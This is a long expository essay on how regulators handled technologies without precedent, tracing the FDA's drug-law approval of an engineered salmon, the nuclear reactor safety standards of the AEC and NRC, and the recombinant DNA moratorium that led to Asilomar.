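# How regulators worked out what to ask about technologies without precedent

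## What agencies do when their categories do not fit

Regulators sort products into categories such as food, drug, pesticide or telephone service, and each category determines what the maker must show. Occasionally someone builds something that the rule-makers never had in mind. Officials must then decide which existing category covers it, or whether it needs a new one, and until they decide, nobody can say what its makers have to prove or to whom. Officials faced this problem with nuclear reactors after the Second World War, and have faced it since with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), laboratory embryos, genetically modified (GM) crops, the internet and the most capable AI models.

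### A salmon under drug law

AquaBounty Technologies, an American company, engineered an Atlantic salmon that reaches full size in roughly half the normal time. It added a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a stretch of DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, that switches the gene on. The United States had no comprehensive statute for engineered animals, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The act's definition of a drug includes anything, other than food, that is intended to affect the structure or function of a person's or an animal's body. Because the inserted DNA makes the fish grow faster, the FDA classed it as a new animal drug and approved the salmon on that basis in November 2015.

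A coalition of environmental and fishing groups sued, complaining that the FDA had stretched the word "drug", which most people connect with medicine, to support a whole regulatory scheme. In *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the agency. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that the Congress of 1938 could not have foreseen engineered animals, but held that the statutory definition governs even where it departs from ordinary usage. He also asked the plaintiffs more than once which agency could regulate such animals if the FDA could not, and got no meaningful answer.

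The FDA's choice of the "drug" category determined what AquaBounty had to prove. The agency's *AquAdvantage Salmon Fact Sheet* reports its findings that the DNA is safe for the fish, that the fish is safe to eat, and that it grows as fast as the company claims. Sellers of ordinary salmon don't have to prove how fast their fish grew, but AquaBounty did because a drug must be shown to work.

The plaintiffs feared that engineered fish would escape and compete or breed with wild salmon, some of them endangered. Drug law did not obviously cover that risk. The FDA told the court that a separate statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, required it to study environmental harm, but that it had to ignore the findings when it ruled on safety. It read "safe" as concerning only the treated animal, the person giving the drug and anyone who ate the animal. In *Institute for Fisheries Resources et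 al v. Burwell et al* (2020) the same court rejected that reading, because Congress had tied safety to the health of "man or animal" and wild salmon are animals. Chhabria also found the environmental study incomplete, because the FDA had carefully estimated how likely the fish were to escape and settle in the wild but had never worked out what would happen to wild salmon if they did.

Judge Chhabria ordered the FDA to finish the environmental analysis. The agency completed an amended assessment in September 2024 and again found no significant impact. Three months later AquaBounty (2024) announced that it would wind down its last working farm and cull the remaining fish. If Congress had given the job to an environmental agency, the company would have had to address the risk of escape first, and officials probably would not have asked about growth rates.

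### The five parts of a regulatory question

A regulatory question is what an agency requires someone to show before or while people use a technology. An applicant cannot answer the question "Is this drug safe and effective?" until officials have settled five things.

| Part | What it settles | The engineered salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which feature brings a case under the rule | A deliberate, heritable change to an animal's DNA |
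| Thing to be shown | What the applicant must establish | Safe for the fish, safe to eat, grows as claimed |
| Evidence accepted | What counts as proof | Data on the inserted DNA, the health of the fish and its safety as food |
| Judge | Who decides | The FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine, with the courts behind it |
| Consequence of failing | What happens otherwise | The DNA becomes an unsafe drug in law |

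Small choices about definitions, evidence and consequences matter a good deal. *Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2025), the FDA's current guidance on approvals, defines the regulated article as the alteration, "not the animal itself", and excludes selective breeding. A breeder who reached the same growth rate by crossing fast-growing fish would need no approval. For the engineered AquAdvantage salmon, the FDA accepted a comparison of hormone levels with those of ordinary farmed salmon from two farms, and found no biologically relevant differences. The *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) also set conditions that kept the fish in tanks on land and out of ocean net pens, and warned the company that departing from them would make the article an unsafe new animal drug.

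The same five parts describe a reactor licence, a laboratory's rules for handling engineered bacteria or a government's test of an AI model, and they help identify which part is in dispute. AquaBounty's opponents first challenged the trigger, arguing that DNA is not a drug, and lost. They then challenged what had to be shown, and largely won.

An agency can also change one part of its approach and leave the others alone. The FDA has kept its trigger for regulating altered animals, but it now sorts them into three risk categories and asks for more evidence as the risk rises. It does not expect developers of animals in the lowest category to consult it before marketing. In the middle category, it reviews data on the product's risks and may then decide not to require an application. Only the highest category goes through full approval.

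### Four strategies

Officials, legislators and scientists have dealt with technologies that fit no existing category in four ways. One is to treat the new thing as a case of something they already regulate, so that the old questions apply, as the FDA did with the salmon's DNA. Another is to create a new body for the technology, as Parliament did in 1990 when it provided for a Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license embryo research in Britain.

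A moratorium halts some activity until somebody answers a stated question. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could judge the hazards. A moratorium can also be de facto, where approvals stop without a formal decision, as happened with GM crops in the European Union after 1998. Under self-governance, a technology's developers write and apply most of the rules, with or without state backing. AI companies do this when they publish safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop.

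The strategies fill in the five parts in different orders. Regulators who reason by analogy borrow all five at once, so they can move quickly but may borrow the wrong ones. A legislature that creates a new body chooses the judge first and may leave that body to work out much of the rest. A moratorium starts with the consequence, sometimes before anyone knows what evidence would justify lifting it. Under self-governance, the developer judges its own technology.

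In practice, people combine these approaches or move from one to the next. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was both a moratorium and an act of self-governance, because scientists imposed it on themselves. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, followed it with guidelines. Agencies also adapt an analogy to the new case. In its 2009 guidance on engineered animals, the FDA applied its veterinary drug rules but conceded that how some requirements applied "may not be obvious". It therefore recommended steps suited to these animals, such as a plan to show that an alteration stays stable over the life of the product. Applicants still work through the headings of a veterinary drug application, including one for methods of measuring drug residues.

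### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials face a timing problem whichever strategy they choose, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s, was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

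A new technology's effects are hard to predict early on, partly because its design keeps changing. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects become evident only once people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. By then the technology is hard to change because suppliers, customers and whole towns have arranged themselves around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

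Because decision-makers will make mistakes, Collingridge advised them to prefer choices they can correct. They should keep several technical options alive, favour many small units over a few huge ones, and watch for entrenchment as it happens. The dilemma is often quoted instead as a reason to despair or to forecast harder, and Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it far more than they use Collingridge's advice.

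Regulators' early answers can become fixed in the same way. When the FDA later approved a salmon farm in Indiana, it relied heavily on its study of the first two sites and repeated that study's omission. Chhabria gave this as a reason to require a full analysis at the start, since an agency that skips an issue in the first approval may never return to it.

The dilemma is a tendency, and sometimes only half of it applies. Scientists knew that radiation was dangerous before anyone built a power reactor. Regulators have also tightened rules late with little difficulty when engineers had already found cheap ways to meet the stricter standard.

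### Questions that science cannot answer

Waiting for knowledge helps only if science can supply it. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that for many regulatory questions it cannot. He called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them.

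Weinberg's first example is low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters accepted for the public at the time, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. To detect a rise that small at the 95 per cent confidence level, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice, or 195 million at 60 per cent confidence.

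The other example is the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers draw a tree of possible failures, assign each component a known failure rate and combine the rates to get a figure such as one accident per ten million reactor-years. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor can fail. Nor can anyone check the estimate directly, which would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if the estimate were right, there would be a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no accident in that time.

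Cost is the obstacle in both examples. Weinberg also classed two other kinds of question as trans-scientific. One is how particular people will behave, because people vary too much for firm prediction. The other is what is worth having, which is a matter of value.

Weinberg argued that scientists should answer whatever science can answer and say honestly where it stops. Experts agree that a boiling-water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped and nothing else intervened. Experts with sound credentials disagree about whether all the rods can ever fail together, and Weinberg wanted that question to go to adversarial hearings, where each side can cross-examine the other. He thought conflicts of value belonged to politics. For some things a regulator might require to be shown, no evidence is sufficient, and the outcome then depends mostly on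 who judges.

A correspondent replying in the journal *Minerva*, in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, found the idea useful but thought that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters in practice because a moratorium makes sense for a question that research could settle in five years, but amounts to a ban if no research will settle the question.

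Regulators can also get around an unanswered question, as Weinberg showed with an example from the radiation dispute. The Atomic Energy Commission had allowed average doses of up to 170 millirems a year to groups living near a nuclear installation, and scientists disputed whether that was harmless. Engineers then learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth as much or less, and regulators lowered the standard to match. This made the original question much less important, though nobody had answered it.

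### Is any technology without precedent?

Lawyers disagree about how new these difficulties are. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told a joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Many supposed gaps in the law are similar, in that general rules already cover the case. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorted the legal problems that follow new technology into four types. People may want special laws to restrict or encourage the technology. They may not know how existing rules apply. Existing rules may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may have lost its purpose. Railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet have all caused such problems.

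The best argument for this view is that it lets regulators apply past experience to new technologies. If most problems are ones of scope and classification, a regulator facing a new machine can learn from the railways. A lawyer who studies one gadget at a time learns "the law of the horse", a collection of rules without general principles. Existing law is also already in force. Opponents of the genetically engineered salmon could offer nothing in place of the drug statute, and if they had won, there would at first have been no meaningful control. *Structuring Techlaw*, by Crootof and Ard, treats technology law as a distinct field with its own method, which fits with the idea that the problems recur.

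Bennett Moses concludes that new technology does pose some new problems for rules. Someone drafting the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park can say in advance whether it covers roller skates, but cannot provide for a machine that nobody has imagined. New technology can also make an existing category ambiguous. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who supplied the egg was necessarily the woman who gave birth, so a rule about the "mother" was clear. Afterwards they could be two different women, and the word no longer showed which one the rule meant.

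Critics' strongest argument against analogy is that a category comes with a list of relevant facts, and officials who adopt it stop looking for others. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. Treating the embryos as children would have required a judge to ask what served their best interests, while treating them as property would have made the couple joint owners. Either label would have settled the dispute without anyone considering what was unusual about it. The state's supreme court rejected both labels, called for "special respect" for the embryos' potential for life, and weighed the two parties' interests directly. The FDA let a category limit what it considered when it claimed that drug law obliged it to disregard its own findings about wild salmon.

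We can test the two views against the FDA's record, because the agency has applied one definition to very different animals. In 2009 it approved, as a new animal drug, DNA that makes a goat produce an anticoagulant in its milk. The analogy worked well because the milk goes into a medicine that the FDA also reviews, so drug law required the company to provide evidence on roughly what people would have worried about. The salmon met the same definition, but it was going to be food, and people worried about rivers and oceans. Whether an old category works depends less on how new the technology is than on whether the category requires someone to provide evidence about the harm people fear. Arguments over historical precedents for AI depend on the same question.

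## Nuclear power: how bad an accident must a reactor survive?

American officials had no existing statute they could apply to nuclear reactors, as the FDA could apply a law written for medicines to an engineered salmon. The government had first built reactors in secret during the war, to make material for bombs. In 1946 Congress gave a new five-member agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a near-monopoly over the technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies, largely because officials feared the country would lose prestige if the Soviet Union developed civilian nuclear power first. Congress told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its plants.

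Under the 1954 act, nobody could build or run a power reactor without the AEC's permission. Proposals for a nuclear-style AI regulator usually copy this feature. The act called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but didn't define the phrase, which left it unclear what an applicant had to show. Regulators first took it to mean that a reactor stood far enough from people, later that it could survive a specified accident, and eventually that serious accidents were rare enough.

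### Distance

In 1947 the AEC asked a committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller to judge the safety of its own reactors. Steam boilers, the nearest familiar machines, exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and American engineers agreed on a standard code only in 1915. Teller's committee could not wait for reactors to fail, because one error might endanger a city, so "the trials had to be on paper". *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how the designer imagined the worst possible accident and added equipment to prevent it. Committee members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they succeeded they rejected the analysis. One engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, and he resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties.

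By 1948 the committee also had a rule of thumb for how much land to keep empty around a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half the radioactive material produced by fission would escape and drift away as a cloud, because early reactors had no building designed to hold it in. After allowing for weather and evacuation time, it calculated that someone at distance R would receive 300 roentgens, enough to kill some of those exposed.

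The formula gives a radius of one mile for a ten-megawatt reactor. A modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, so R is a little over 17 miles. The empty circle would cover about 940 square miles, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. Utilities wanted plants close to the cities they served because long transmission lines cost money, and none could have bought that much land near a city.

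Engineers offered containment buildings as a substitute for empty land around a reactor. General Electric's designers enclosed a naval test reactor near Schenectady, New York, in a large steel shell, and almost every later American power reactor had a containment building of some kind. In 1956 the AEC permitted a plant at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. Distance still had some value. *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to the AEC's chairman from about 1958, explained that distance reduces the hazard at the boundary and gives time to move people. But nobody had worked out how much distance a containment building could replace, so the AEC decided each case separately.

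### The promoter as judge

Congress had considered separate agencies for promoting and regulating nuclear power in 1954. It left both jobs with the AEC because two agencies would have competed for the few people who understood reactors. Most AEC officials shared Commissioner Willard Libby's fear that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The arrangement caused trouble within two years. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which is meant to produce more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there safely. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.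 The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report, then approved construction by three votes to one and put the word "conditional" in the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily act before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme.

Walker and Wellock (2010) argue in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. Because the agency was responsible for both safety and reactor development, it tended to treat the missing evidence as something it could collect later. The book does not accuse the AEC of ignoring safety.

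### The worst case and the liability cap

Companies wanted to know who would pay for a catastrophe before they would build reactors. In a 1957 report for the AEC known as WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated how much harm an accident could do. WASH-740 assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, about 30 miles from a major city, that had run for 180 days, long enough to build up a nearly full load of radioactive material. In the worst case, half of that material escaped into the air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage.

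The researchers had much less evidence about how likely an accident was. Some experts refused to give numbers. Those who agreed put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, a ten-thousandfold range, and the researchers warned that the figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They still used them for a rough comparison. With 100 reactors, the most pessimistic figure implies one such accident in 1,000 years. If each killed 3,000 people, that would average three deaths a year, or about one American in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 killed by cars.

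Private insurers would cover $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the government's share rather arbitrarily, to avoid promising the industry unlimited money. The worst accident described in WASH-740 would have cost more than twelve times the cap, though Congress could vote further payments. Representative Chet Holifield called the bill a subsidy presented as protection for the public. Its supporters replied that victims would otherwise depend on whatever a bankrupt utility could pay.

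Anderson used the bill to repair some of the damage from the Detroit case. He attached clauses that made the advisory committee permanent and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications and hold a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to get the insurance.

### The maximum credible accident

Case-by-case judgement became harder to defend as applications accumulated. In 1958 a cooperative planned a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. It calculated that a person who stood at the edge of the site for eight hours after an accident would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. (The rem measures the biological effect of radiation, and for X-rays one rem equals one roentgen.) The advisers thought this dose was much too high to use as a standard, but approved the site on condition that the cooperative acquired more land and the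 containment met its specified leakage rate. The commissioners asked what standard the advisers were applying. AEC staff proposed minimum distances in 1959, but withdrew them after utilities complained that fixed numbers would soon be out of date and hard to change.

The regulators settled on the maximum credible accident, which they defined as the single equipment failure or operating error, among those they considered realistic, that would release the most radioactive material. This was a compromise between two unworkable positions. Requiring a reactor to be safe in the worst conceivable accident would have put it hundreds of miles from people, while trusting every safety device to work would have let them approve a reactor anywhere.

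For reactors cooled by ordinary water, regulators decided that the worst accident to plan for was the complete rupture of a large cooling pipe. The water would flash into steam and the fuel would melt. All of the noble gases, half of the iodine and similar elements, and 1 per cent of the solids would enter the containment building. Together they would carry about 16 per cent of the total radioactivity. The regulators assumed that the building would stay intact and leak 0.1 per cent of its contents a day.

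An applicant could then calculate doses at various distances, and the AEC's siting rule of 1962 set limits for them.

| Area | Requirement under the siting rule | Draft AEC distance for 1,500 thermal megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area, which the operator controls | At its edge, no more than 25 rems to the whole body or 300 to the thyroid in the first two hours | 0.7 miles |
| Low population zone | At its outer edge, the same doses over the whole accident | 13.3 miles |
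| Nearest centre of more than about 25,000 people | At least one and a third times as far away as the zone's outer edge | 17.7 miles |

The old formula would have required 12 miles of empty land for the same reactor. The regulators took the 25-rem figure from a recommended once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. No official body had recommended an emergency dose for radioactive iodine, and experts disagreed, so the regulators based the 300-rem limit on what many experts considered safe. The AEC called the rule an interim guide, but the version in FindLaw's copy of the federal code still refers applicants to a sample calculation dated March 1962.

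This approach gave applicants a question they could answer with engineering calculations. Its weakness was that it depended on regulators' judgment of which accidents were "credible". Their list could be as incomplete as the failure trees that Weinberg distrusted, and the accident they specified was one in which the last barrier held.

### The core melts through

Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. A larger core gives off more heat after shutdown, and the makers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If cooling failed, the molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome. Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, describes how David Okrent, a member of the advisory committee, looked for the moment when regulators noticed this danger. Minutes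 from November 1965 treated a core melt and a containment failure as independent events. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what molten fuel would do to the building.

The advisers wanted research on containment that could withstand a melted core. Manufacturers proposed instead to make emergency cooling so reliable that a melt would not be credible, and the AEC largely adopted this approach. Applicants then had to show that the cooling would work, but experimental evidence was scarce. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from an electrically heated model core nine inches long and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the new water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

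The model differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail, but it undermined the calculations the AEC relied on. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and issued interim criteria in June 1971. Critics found out and forced public hearings that lasted 135 days. The AEC made only small, though important, changes to the criteria, but the hearings exposed disagreement among its own experts.

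### Why Congress split the AEC

The AEC had meanwhile refused to consider harms other than radiation. Power plants discharge warm water that can kill fish, and nuclear plants discharge more of it than coal plants. The AEC argued that its statute covered only radiological hazards, and the courts agreed. Congress then passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which later obliged the FDA to study escaping salmon. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow interpretation of its new duties made "a mockery of the Act".

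Critics compared the AEC's double role to a fox guarding a henhouse. They could point to the Detroit permit, the secrecy about the cooling tests and the diversion of money from research on existing reactors to the breeder programme. The industry complained that licensing was too slow, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave reactor development to one agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC inherited the AEC's rules and caseload, so its creation did not by itself change how bad an accident a reactor had to survive.

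### Probability

The AEC had also commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, to better answer the question that WASH-740's experts could only guess at. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975. The NRC describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

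Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the valves, pumps, wires and human mistakes that could cause it. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch in the event tree. For illustration, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling failed one time in 100, the core would melt by this route once in 100,000 reactor-years.

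Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead when failures have a common cause. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but much more often if the pumps share a cable. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

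The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for a country with 100 reactors. It predicted that most melts would do little harm outside the plant, and concluded that reactors posed much less risk to the public than fires, dam failures or air crashes. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis called the method a real advance and urged the NRC to use it more widely. But the panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary misrepresented the study. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

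On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, whose instruments did not show what was happening, reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident.

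Three Mile Island supported the regulators' insistence on several layers of protection but discredited their choice of which accident to plan for. They had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, and this was a small leak that people made worse. WASH-1400 had already found that small leaks and human error contributed more to risk than a large rupture, but the licensing rules did not reflect this. Similar malfunctions had also occurred at other plants, and nobody had collected and circulated the reports. One accident cannot establish a probability, but if the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of seeing one in the few hundred reactor-years that American power reactors had run was around 2 per cent.

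The NRC then added questions about operator training, control-room design and small faults. It also relied on distance again, this time by requiring an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles. This gave state governments leverage. New York refused to help plan for the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial operation. Massachusetts also refused to help plan for Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire, but the NRC eventually accepted a plan drawn up without Massachusetts.

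### How safe is safe enough?

A probability is useful to a regulator only if there is a limit to compare it with, and setting that limit is the kind of value judgement that Weinberg thought science could not make. The NRC's commissioners made it in August 1986, in a statement of safety goals. They said that a plant should add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours, and should pose no greater risk to society than other practical ways of generating electricity.

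They then decided that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit is one in 2 million a year. The same 0.1 per cent applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles, which comes to roughly one in 500,000 a year.

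An applicant does not have to meet these goals to get a licence. The NRC uses them to judge its own rules, and it still tests a reactor mainly by whether it can withstand specified accidents and has backup systems. In the 1980s the NRC's estimates of core-melt frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In 1997 the commissioners required a containment spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although the risk analysis indicated that the plant was safe enough without it.

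### Did regulation make reactors unaffordable?

The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received its operating licence in 1960. It cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or about $220 per kilowatt. Seabrook applied in 1973, received its operating licence in 1990 and cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or more than $5,200 per kilowatt. General prices rose a little over fourfold between the two, so the real cost per kilowatt rose about fivefold. Consultants at Towers Perrin, writing for an industry group in 1994, accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". They said it prescribed methods when it should have specified results, and failed to separate important safety issues from trivial ones. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, accepted that the agency had contributed to rising operating costs.

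Defenders of the NRC blame the industry for much of the rise in construction costs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold some early plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, so the prices of the 1960s were never a fair baseline. Utilities then jumped from 200-megawatt plants to 1,000-megawatt ones with little operating experience. Very large coal plants, which the NRC does not regulate, disappointed their owners too. Orders for new reactors stopped in 1978, before Three Mile Island. In 2012, the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia under a procedure that resolves most safety questions before construction, but they still came into service about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost.

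Vogtle suggests that faster licensing would not be enough to make reactors cheap. The rules themselves may still add to the cost, because they also determine what a builder must install and document. The critics' best point is that NRC officials are held responsible for accidents but not for the pollution from a coal plant that runs because a reactor was never built.

President Donald Trump took up that argument in Executive Order 14300, issued on 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard to the downsides of its caution, ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and told it to reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress took a similar duty away from the regulators in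 1974.

The NRC responded in July 2026 with a 553-page proposal that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly its most consequential in a generation. It has since finalised narrower changes. One lets companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design or site that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another sets a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest, and starts them during the technical review. The standards for a licence stay the same (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*,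 a July 2026 study of five decades of NRC reform, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the current wave is producing real gains in efficiency, but warn that poorly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

The most delicate change affects the advisory committee that descends from Teller's. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This should spare its part-time experts much routine work. But the committee's most important warning, its 1966 warning about molten cores, concerned larger versions of a familiar design. Under the new rule, somebody would have to recognise such a problem as significant before the committee took it up.

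## Recombinant DNA: how much containment does an experiment need?

When biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, they did not know whether they had created a hazard. Engineers had known that radiation kills when they built reactors, so regulators there argued about how bad an accident to plan for. To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms, joins the pieces into one molecule, and puts it into a host cell. The host, usually a bacterium, copies the foreign DNA each time it divides.

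No agency had a rule for a harmless bacterium carrying a toad's gene. The obvious analogy was the precautions laboratories already took with known germs, which were graded by how dangerous each germ was. But somebody had to decide which germ a new combination resembled, with no cases of illness as evidence.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use the monkey virus SV40 to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz also wondered whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. Mertz described the plans that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg's group meant to use the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which lives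 in the human gut.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that some batches of polio vaccine, grown in monkey kidney cells, had already exposed people to SV40. The available records on several million recipients suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer. These records were reassuring about the virus, but they could not show what its genes would do inside a bacterium that multiplies in the gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and, that autumn, postponed the step that would have put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

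Berg's early methods were cumbersome. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that made splicing much easier, because it leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid made its host resistant to a different antibiotic.

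Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private gathering of specialists in New Hampshire. One listener exclaimed that researchers could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants agreed, after about half an hour, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Academy put Berg in charge.

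### What the 1974 letter asked for

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin gene or an antibiotic resistance that their strain lacked, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in a way not already found in nature;
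- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to a plasmid, or to other viral DNA, that could copy itself.

The signatories only cautioned colleagues to weigh carefully any experiment joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses, since many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. They asked the director of NIH to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the new molecules and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

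The eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. They were holding back from work they were well placed to do, but they could not make anyone else stop. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile research. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop experiments of the first type that he had already begun. Some Europeans were suspicious. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague call the pause a "closed shop", in which the Americans had collected the first interesting results and would now keep others out. The European Molecular Biology Organization still supported the call, and helped pay for Europeans to attend the meeting.

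The signatories said the pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods for stopping the molecules from spreading. Biologists met the second condition, which did not require them to find out whether the molecules were dangerous.

### Four days at Asilomar

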